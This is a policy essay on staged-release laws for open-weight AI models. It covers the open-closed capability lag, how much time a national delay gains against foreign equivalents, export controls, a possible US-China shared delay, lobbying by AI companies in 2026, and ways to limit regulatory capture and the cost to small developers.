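*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. Chinese companies made all four. The best closed models are still mostly American, so the lag between open and closed models roughly indicates how long it takes for a new American capability to appear in a model anyone can download.

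Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability score, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months.

The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. According to its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had been released almost seven months before it. AISI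 therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models it tested in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from 16 October, of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

These averages may not hold for the next model. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a preliminary test of Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the newest frontier models.

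A model that is less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### What a national delay buys

Suppose a domestic model is ready to publish in month h, and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent in month f. Without a staged-release law, the capability becomes public in month h, or in month f if that comes first. If the law delays the domestic model by d months, the capability becomes public in month h + d or month f, whichever is earlier. The difference between the two dates is what the world gains:

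gain = the smaller of d and f − h, and never less than zero.

For a frontier developer that wants to publish its weights, Epoch's four-month average is a reasonable first guess at f − h. On that guess, a three-month delay would gain three months of protection. A nine-month delay would gain only four, because the foreign model would arrive after four months and further delay would add nothing.

In some cases, a mandatory delay would achieve nothing. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, eleven days after Alibaba had released a version of Qwen 3 that scored higher on Epoch's index (145.8 against 140.8). The margins of error overlap, and the two models were also close on OpenAI's own biology tests. A law that made OpenAI wait another three months would have denied attackers nothing of consequence and probably lost OpenAI some customers to Alibaba.

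| Case | Foreign equivalent arrives | Delay | Months the world gains | Months the developer waits for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, short delay | 4 months later | 3 months | 3 | 0 |
| Frontier model, long delay | 4 months later | 9 months | 4 | 5 |
| Model that an open rival already matches | Already public | 3 months | 0 | 3 |

The rule applies to Chinese developers too. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards first. Epoch still ranked it the top open model for cyber capabilities in October, so the two-week delay was probably a real but short gain.

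A regulator that used the average lag in the formula would overestimate the benefit of a long delay. Suppose the foreign model is equally likely to arrive after one, four or ten months. The average lag is five months, so a six-month delay appears to gain five months. It actually gains one, four or six months, an average of 3.7, because the gain can't exceed the delay however late the foreign model arrives.

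The foreign model also has to match the domestic one in the ability that worries the regulator. A rival with the same general score as the invented model Heron might be useless for attacking industrial controllers, in which case delaying Heron would still protect the manufacturers. A large foreign model may also be harder to run. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, and Cornelißen puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Many more people could run a smaller domestic model with the same abilities. The regulator would have to test the foreign model to settle such questions, but it wouldn't need the developer's permission once the weights were public.

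The date f also depends partly on what domestic developers do. While a model is available through an API, other companies can distil it, and a longer API stage gives them more time and material. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House published a report alleging that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distil American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. On the other hand, publishing the weights would give imitators a finished model to build on. The same report describes how the American company Anysphere built the main model behind its Cursor coding tool on a base model from Moonshot. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it is safest to treat the formula as a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction.

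### Has any developer moved or held back a model?

No developer is known to have relocated to escape AI safety rules. The closest examples involve Chinese companies and technology export rules. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Chinese authorities investigated Manus and several other AI start-ups for possible export violations, as part of their scrutiny of companies that relocate abroad. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. These cases show that a government can pursue a company that has already moved, at least when the technology or the founders came from its territory.

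The largest American developers would find it hard to leave the United States completely. Hedlin cites an estimate that the country hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so a company that moved its headquarters abroad might still train its models there. A small laboratory could move more easily. The easiest way to avoid the law would be to stay and send a finished model's weights to a foreign partner to publish. A staged-release law should therefore treat the transfer of unreleased weights to anyone the law doesn't cover as publication.

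Companies have been more willing to withhold a model from a market than to leave that market. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its image-reading Llama models out of the European Union because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Reports at the time linked the decision mainly to data-protection law, not the AI Act. After the US export order in June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality. Neither company was responding to a staged-release duty, but Meta's choice suggests how a foreign developer might respond to one. Its license could exclude the country that imposed the duty, but people there could still download the weights once they were published elsewhere.

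### Conditions on selling and hosting

MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Under a staged-release law, this would keep domestic developers from losing customers to foreign rivals that skipped the stages. But attackers could still use a model that isn't lawfully on sale. If the foreign developer publishes anyway, f stays the same, and the world gains no extra time. The condition lengthens the delay only if the developer would rather wait than lose the American market.

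Some foreign developers might wait in order to keep their American customers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report, notes that Chinese AI companies are increasingly looking for customers abroad and that Z.AI offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. If such a company expected $200 million a year from American customers and thought a three-month wait would cost it $50 million elsewhere, it would probably wait. If it expected only $10 million from those customers, it would probably publish without waiting. American criminals could then still get the model, while the law would keep it from American businesses.

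The EU already applies its AI Act to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider of a model that poses systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. That gives the European Commission someone to contact. Its fines have force against a company that earns money in Europe, but very little against a laboratory with no European customers or assets. The Commission could ask such a laboratory to withdraw its weights from the European market, but copies would still be available on servers elsewhere.

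Governments could also bar model-sharing sites and cloud providers from offering a covered model, domestic or foreign, until the regulator had tested it. MacCarthy argues that banning a dangerous model from these services would drive it underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't use it. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues instead that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights.

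Both views are partly right, because the effect of a duty on cloud providers depends on who the attacker is. Casual misusers often take whatever is easiest to find, and many would need a cloud provider because few people own machines that can run a model the size of GLM-5.3. A state-backed group has its own computers and could download the weights from a site that American law doesn't reach, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. The duty would achieve much less for a small model that works on a laptop.

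Large hosts would at least be easy to identify. Z.AI's license for GLM-5.3 requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.AI security review once their revenue exceeds a set level, as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* explains. A regulator could impose a similar rule on the same companies.

The test would have to be quick, or hosts would face long waits for models that people could already get elsewhere. The Kimi K3 assessment is encouraging. The British and American institutes had preliminary results within 11 days of the start of hosted access, while the weights were still unreleased. But they were fortunate that Moonshot offered hosted access first. A developer that posted its weights without warning would leave no time for testing before release.

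#### The bill on government devices

Congress has so far concentrated on keeping Chinese models out of government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Nick LaLota (Republican) introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill is before the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Members of both parties introduced a similar bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, in both houses in 2025, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

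A ban of this kind might protect agencies from hidden faults in a foreign model, but it does not delay the model's release or stop anyone from using it against an agency. It could also take a useful tool away from government defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its systems, and a federal agency under the ban would need an equally good open model from somewhere else to do the same.

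The House report of November goes further and recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but it concedes that the United States lacks open alternatives that match them on price and performance. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they used Chinese models. If a staged-release law delayed American open models while companies could freely adopt Chinese ones, it would increase the dependence that the committee chairs want to reduce.

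### Export controls in both directions

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so an American control can't keep a Chinese model out of the United States. Khawam's chokepoints must also come before publication. Limiting the supply of advanced chips is one way to act that early, and it makes training an equivalent model slower and more expensive for foreign developers. In terms of the rule, this moves f later. An August 2026 Just Security article concluded that export controls may gain time, but can't determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. Nobody knows how long the present lag would be without the chip controls.

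Controls on access to American models may push foreign customers toward models from other countries. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order against Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and advertised it as a model that any business could run regardless of borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presents these releases as the market's response to the order. The developers must have prepared them well before the order, so it didn't cause them, but it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

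The US tried export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. According to a Center for Data Innovation account cited by CEPA, a think tank, the controls left innocent users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little sign that they worked, and the Clinton administration loosened them in 1996. A Just Security commentary opposed export controls on open models for similar reasons and recommended matching each model's form of release to its risk. Staged release is closer to that recommendation than a rule based on nationality.

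#### China's draft controls

China may itself delay some foreign access to Chinese weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). On 16 October, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

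The draft covers the weights and other core technology of large models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or hold a leading position worldwide, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Access through an API, a website or an app would stay outside the controls, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Like a staged-release law, the draft distinguishes between using a hosted model and receiving its weights.

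It may still have little effect on open releases. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the ministry has promised simple procedures, such as automatic licenses, for exports that involve open-source AI. An automatic license would record a release without delaying it. On 17 November, the law firm said the list was still a draft and warned companies not to rely on the promised exemptions until it was final.

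One part of the scheme has applied since 16 October. Exporters of the listed technologies must register certain transfers in advance, including licenses that let people abroad use a model's weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for an interim registration system in earlier revisions of the list, and interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license. The published triggers don't make clear whether posting weights for anyone to download requires registration. If Beijing eventually required approval for each open release, f would move later and an American or European delay would gain more time. But officials could approve releases for commercial or diplomatic reasons, and other governments would have no say in the test for approval.

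### A delay that two countries share

An agreement between states would gain more time than any of the national measures. If the foreign developer also has to wait d months after its model is ready, the capability becomes public d months after the first of the two models is ready, so the world gains the full d months. In the gpt-oss example, a three-month wait that applied to both OpenAI and Alibaba would have gained three months instead of none. An agreement therefore adds the most time when a national law alone would gain little.

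The agreement wouldn't need many members at first. By a count Hedlin cites, the United States developed 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each. A third country could still undermine the agreement, because the time gained would last only until that country's developers published an equivalent model. Developers might also move to countries outside the agreement, which they have had no reason to do so far.

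Compliance with a staged-release agreement would be easier to check than compliance with a limit on training, since anyone can see when a company posts its weights. It would be harder to check whether each government tests honestly and applies the same standard. To help with this, each side's institute could test the other's models through an API before the final stage, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. It would also be harder to detect a government that quietly passed unreleased weights to its own agencies, but the agreement isn't meant to prevent that.

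In September 2026 the United States and China launched a consultation framework and a crisis-communication line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. The article doesn't cover the release of model weights. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control if they keep to a clear, narrow and technical common interest. He points out that they already work together against child-pornography networks and online scam centres. A shared waiting period for a few named dangers might be clear, narrow and technical enough.

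There is some sign of interest in China. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry explained the October draft by citing the risk that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure. A governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, Z.AI's two-week delay was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for holding back weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

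However, a common delay for open weights would hurt Chinese companies more, because they have used open weights to win users worldwide, while the leading American laboratories mostly sell access to closed models. Hedlin warns that Beijing might see the proposal as a pretext for weakening its industry. He wants the US government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet safety and performance standards, so that both countries would have something to hold back. That would be expensive, and it would add to the supply of powerful open models until the countries reached an agreement. MacCarthy suggests a cheaper first step, which is for Washington to stop exempting open models from its own reviews. He argues that the exemption gave up something Washington could have offered to trade.

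Until there is such an agreement, a national law needs a rule for when a comparable foreign model appears. The regulator could have 14 days to test the foreign model in the risk area that is delaying the domestic one. If the two are about equally capable in that area, and about as easy to run, the domestic developer could publish. The foreign model shouldn't automatically become the baseline for later decisions, or small steps could add up again. The rule should also exclude any foreign model that the domestic developer, its subsidiaries or its partners helped to build. Otherwise a company could end its waiting period by arranging for a partner abroad to publish first.

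## Would mandatory staging favor the largest companies?

The date on which a developer may publish a model affects the income of both the developer and its competitors. A staged-release law would probably favour large companies that sell hosted access, because they could earn money while others waited. Legislators could remove much of this advantage by drafting the law carefully, but they would find it harder to stop companies from shaping the rules in their own favour. In 2026, companies on both sides of the open-weights debate lobbied hard.

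### Earning money during the wait

Suppose two companies finish equally capable models, and the law requires three months of API access and a set of tests before either may publish its weights. One company already sells API access and never publishes weights. The other publishes its models and charges businesses to adapt them. The table shows invented figures for their first three months.

| | Sells API access, never publishes weights | Lives by publishing weights |
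|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of hosting and monitoring | $1 million | $4 million |
| Revenue from hosted access | $30 million | $2 million |
| Cost of tests for publishing weights | None | $4 million |
| Result | $29 million gain | $6 million loss |

The second company loses money on a service its customers didn't ask for and hasn't yet started the work they pay for. If the model stays competitive for eight months, the wait also takes up more than a third of that time.

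Some companies that publish weights, such as Moonshot and Thinking Machines, also sell hosted access, so an API stage would cost them little. The requirement would burden university groups, non-profits and small laboratories most. Even if they paid a cloud company to run the stage, someone would still have to watch the accounts for misuse.

Testing would widen the difference, because its cost depends mainly on the attacker the testers imitate and hardly at all on the developer's size. The sample advancement test could need $4 million of computing for one model. The estimate by Upadhyay and colleagues implies that training a frontier model costs roughly $93 million, so the tests would add about 4% to that cost. For a laboratory that had trained its model for $10 million, they would add 40%. Staff, lawyers and repeat tests would add further costs. *Responsibility follows control* warns that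 rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy might protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

Closed developers would also find legal duties easier to meet. The AI Frontiers commentary notes that they control who uses their models, which helps them comply with licensing rules and export controls and deal with uncertain liability. It adds that the customs guiding courts and agencies come mainly from closed companies.

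Large companies could tilt the tests without meaning to. They employ many of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator would ask them for help, and those people would naturally suggest the methods they use at work. A test built around account logs is easy for an API company but difficult for a laboratory that has never had accounts. Any company with a model close to release would also care a lot about the reference date, which could have determined how easily gpt-oss passed the sample test.

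A company that never publishes weights would never face the final test. Publishing weights can't be undone, which is a good reason for the difference, but the test also keeps a free competitor off the market. If open models do well, AI could become more like a commodity and squeeze the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Suppose a closed company earns $100 million a month and would lose a tenth of that to a free rival. Each month of delay would be worth $10 million to the closed company. Axios adds that restrictions could also hurt such companies by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

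### The lobbying of 2026

These interests became public in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for American start-ups, wrote to President Trump and other officials. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 companies backed the letter. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the association warned a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The association asked for targeted safeguards instead. One member, Suhail Doshi, told Politico that a ban "would be great for Anthropic", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*.

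Two days later, technology companies published a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, according to AI Central. Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

The letter does not mention staged release. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer cannot control them after release. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It argues for protections tied to demonstrated harms. A staged-release law would apply before any harm occurred, so many signatories would probably oppose it, especially where test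 results were unclear.

Many of these companies also stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models. OpenAI sells mostly closed models, but Forlini suggests it may have worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer. It had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

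Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against distillation. AI Central observes that these proposals fit the company's commercial position, since the export controls and the action against distillation would protect what it spends on training. OpenAI also supported compulsory evaluations in its September request to Congress.

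Federal filings show how much three of these companies spent on lobbying. The quarterly figures below come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The nine-month totals for Anthropic and OpenAI combine these with the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The lobbying topics come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, except for safety standards, which come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

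| Company | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 | Reported topics closest to staged release | July letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million | Competition policy, export controls | Signed |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million | AI safety standards, export controls | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million | Cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust protection | Signed |

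All three companies set quarterly records for lobbying spending. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the comparison is approximate. Other companies spend more. UA.News reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021. Both signed the letter, so the closed-model developers were not the only side with money. A small laboratory is unlikely to employ a lobbyist, whereas six large AI companies employed 307 in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

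The totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for or whether they succeeded. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a company that lists a bill in its filing may support some of the bill's provisions and oppose others. The filings also leave out political donations. Forlini reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to a political committee supporting Trump. That is about 17 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying from July to September.

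MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association for the exemption of open-weight models from the August review framework. He thinks the campaign achieved more than its aim of preventing restrictions on Chinese models. The exemption helped American developers such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI as well as Chinese ones. The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for Amodei. Open models might still face review later if their abilities improved sharply, according to American media reports relayed in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

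When the US government set different rules for open and closed models in 2026, it put the heavier burden on closed developers. A staged-release law would shift that burden to open developers at the last stage, and the companies that won the exemption would have reason to oppose it.

### Capture or a cost advantage?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends a rule to serve its own interests instead of the public's. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Developers that keep their model weights private could make the test for publishing weights needlessly hard, while chip makers and hosting companies could get open weights exempted even when the evidence supported the test.

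Large companies can gain a cost advantage from testing rules without influencing them. Even a fair test, written by a regulator with no help from industry, would cost a small laboratory a larger share of its budget. If the test prevented serious harm, repealing it would be the wrong response, but the government could pay for it.

Showing regulatory capture requires more than finding a company that benefits from a rule. Carpenter's standard, set out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss, requires an account of what the public interest called for and evidence that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest. It also requires evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to plausibly cause it.

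By that standard, the case that the August exemption was capture is incomplete. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, and Nvidia and its allies campaigned openly, but officials may have had other reasons. The White House AI adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open weights, according to Axios, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check which of these reasons mattered. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. That suggests a close relationship, but the lobbying came three months after the decision.

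There is less evidence of capture by closed developers, mainly because Congress has not enacted their proposals. AI Frontiers says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for a licensing requirement for developers, which could keep competitors out. But it says that large technology companies protested when the Biden administration made developers report their safety tests, and that they still resist the EU's testing rules. Companies that saw testing mainly as a barrier to competitors would have less reason to object. Anthropic's draft bill would cover only very large developers, sparing most small competitors.

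Companies could more easily capture regulation through bodies that they help to run. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokers' watchdog, and The Straits Times reports that it would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. The September accord could also lead to capture. Officials met six signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and the companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If Congress later copied those standards into law, small developers would have to follow practices that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had designed for themselves.

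To check whether costs favor large companies, a regulator could publish the developer's size, testing bill, waiting time and result for every application. If small developers waited longer than large ones with similar models, or stopped applying, costs would be a likely explanation. Signs that companies had captured the regulator might include a threshold just above the score of an adviser's own model, or rules whose wording matched a company's submission.

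Approval rates alone would rarely show whether the regulator favored well-connected companies. Suppose it approved nine of ten applications from companies with staff on its advisory committee, and five of ten from other companies. If the two groups had the same chance of approval, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 14% of the time. A law covering only a few frontier models might take years to produce even 20 applications. The better-connected companies might also have prepared better applications.

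Records of meetings and drafts would be stronger evidence. Some may emerge in 2027, because incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate ties between the White House and industry, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Reducing the advantage

#### Sparing small models

A computing threshold exempts most small developers from the law, but AI Frontiers warns that it creates a "regulatory cliff", where all the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold. A developer of open models might stay below it to avoid the risk, even if a slightly larger model would be harmless. Raising the threshold would only move the problem to larger models.

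A short first check would make the jump in testing costs smaller. Testers would compare a version of the model without refusals to the reference models. They would go on to the full test, which involves training the model further, only if it came close to the reference models or beat them. If the first check cost $200,000, the full test cost $4 million, and one model in ten needed both, the average would be $600,000 per model.

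The first check could miss abilities that appear only after further training, so the regulator should exempt a model only if it scores below the reference models by more than further training usually adds.

#### Paying for tests publicly

If the government paid for testing, a small laboratory would no longer need $4 million before it could publish. At that price, ten full tests a year would cost the government $40 million in computing. Congress could recover the money through a levy on covered developers in proportion to their AI revenue.

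The statute should set the formula for the levy, because companies that set it themselves could threaten to cut the budget of a regulator that displeased them. Public funding would also end testers' reliance on the developer for their fee. The July letter asked the government to invest in evaluation tools, so some of its signatories might support public funding even if they opposed a power to refuse release.

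Even with public funding, developers would still have to prepare files and answer questions. Those that submitted weights for testing instead of hosting the model would also depend on the testers to keep the weights secure.

#### Deadlines

Small companies are less able to afford delays. Suppose a start-up spends $3 million a month and can't earn anything from its new model until it publishes the weights. If the authority is two months late, the start-up loses $6 million, which might be enough to close it. A large company with an API would keep earning from its model in the meantime.

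Enforceable deadlines would help small developers most. The authority should also take applications in the order they arrive and publish the queue, because a company with a large Washington office could otherwise press for faster treatment. Sending late cases to an independent board would still help small developers, as long as the board had a deadline too.

#### Conflicts of interest

Anyone who votes on a threshold or a release should have no financial interest in the outcome and should not have worked recently for a company that does. These rules should cover chip makers, cloud companies and investors as well as developers. If they covered only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, an Nvidia employee could help decide how strictly to treat open models.

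A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude much of the available expertise, since most new AI researchers go to work in industry. The regulator could let company experts explain methods and comment on drafts in public, while leaving the decisions to people without a stake. It should also seek advice from small open-weight developers and pay for their time, because a university group can't easily spare someone for months of meetings. Security officials would have to keep some test details secret, but the regulator could still publish who had advised it and what each adviser stood to gain.

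#### Access to closed models

A legislature could also require closed developers to let vetted researchers study their most capable models. Researchers would work on the developer's servers, with the right to fine-tune a copy, test it with its refusals removed and publish unflattering results. The duty would place some of the cost of staging on closed companies, which already have the servers and don't have to pass the final test.

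Requiring companies to give outsiders access to their closed models would address one of the stronger points in the July letter, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It would also give the authority early warning of abilities that open models may soon have. But a company could undermine the duty by charging high fees or imposing broad confidentiality terms, so the regulator would have to limit both. Even if access cost a closed company $2 million a year, the company would still gain far more from mandatory staging if it delayed a free competitor by three months and each month of delay were worth $10 million.

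Researcher access would also not help a clinic that needs to run a model on its own computers. The Manhattan Institute's proposal to give laboratories antitrust protection in return for regular open releases would help the clinic more, because participating laboratories would have to publish their models' weights.
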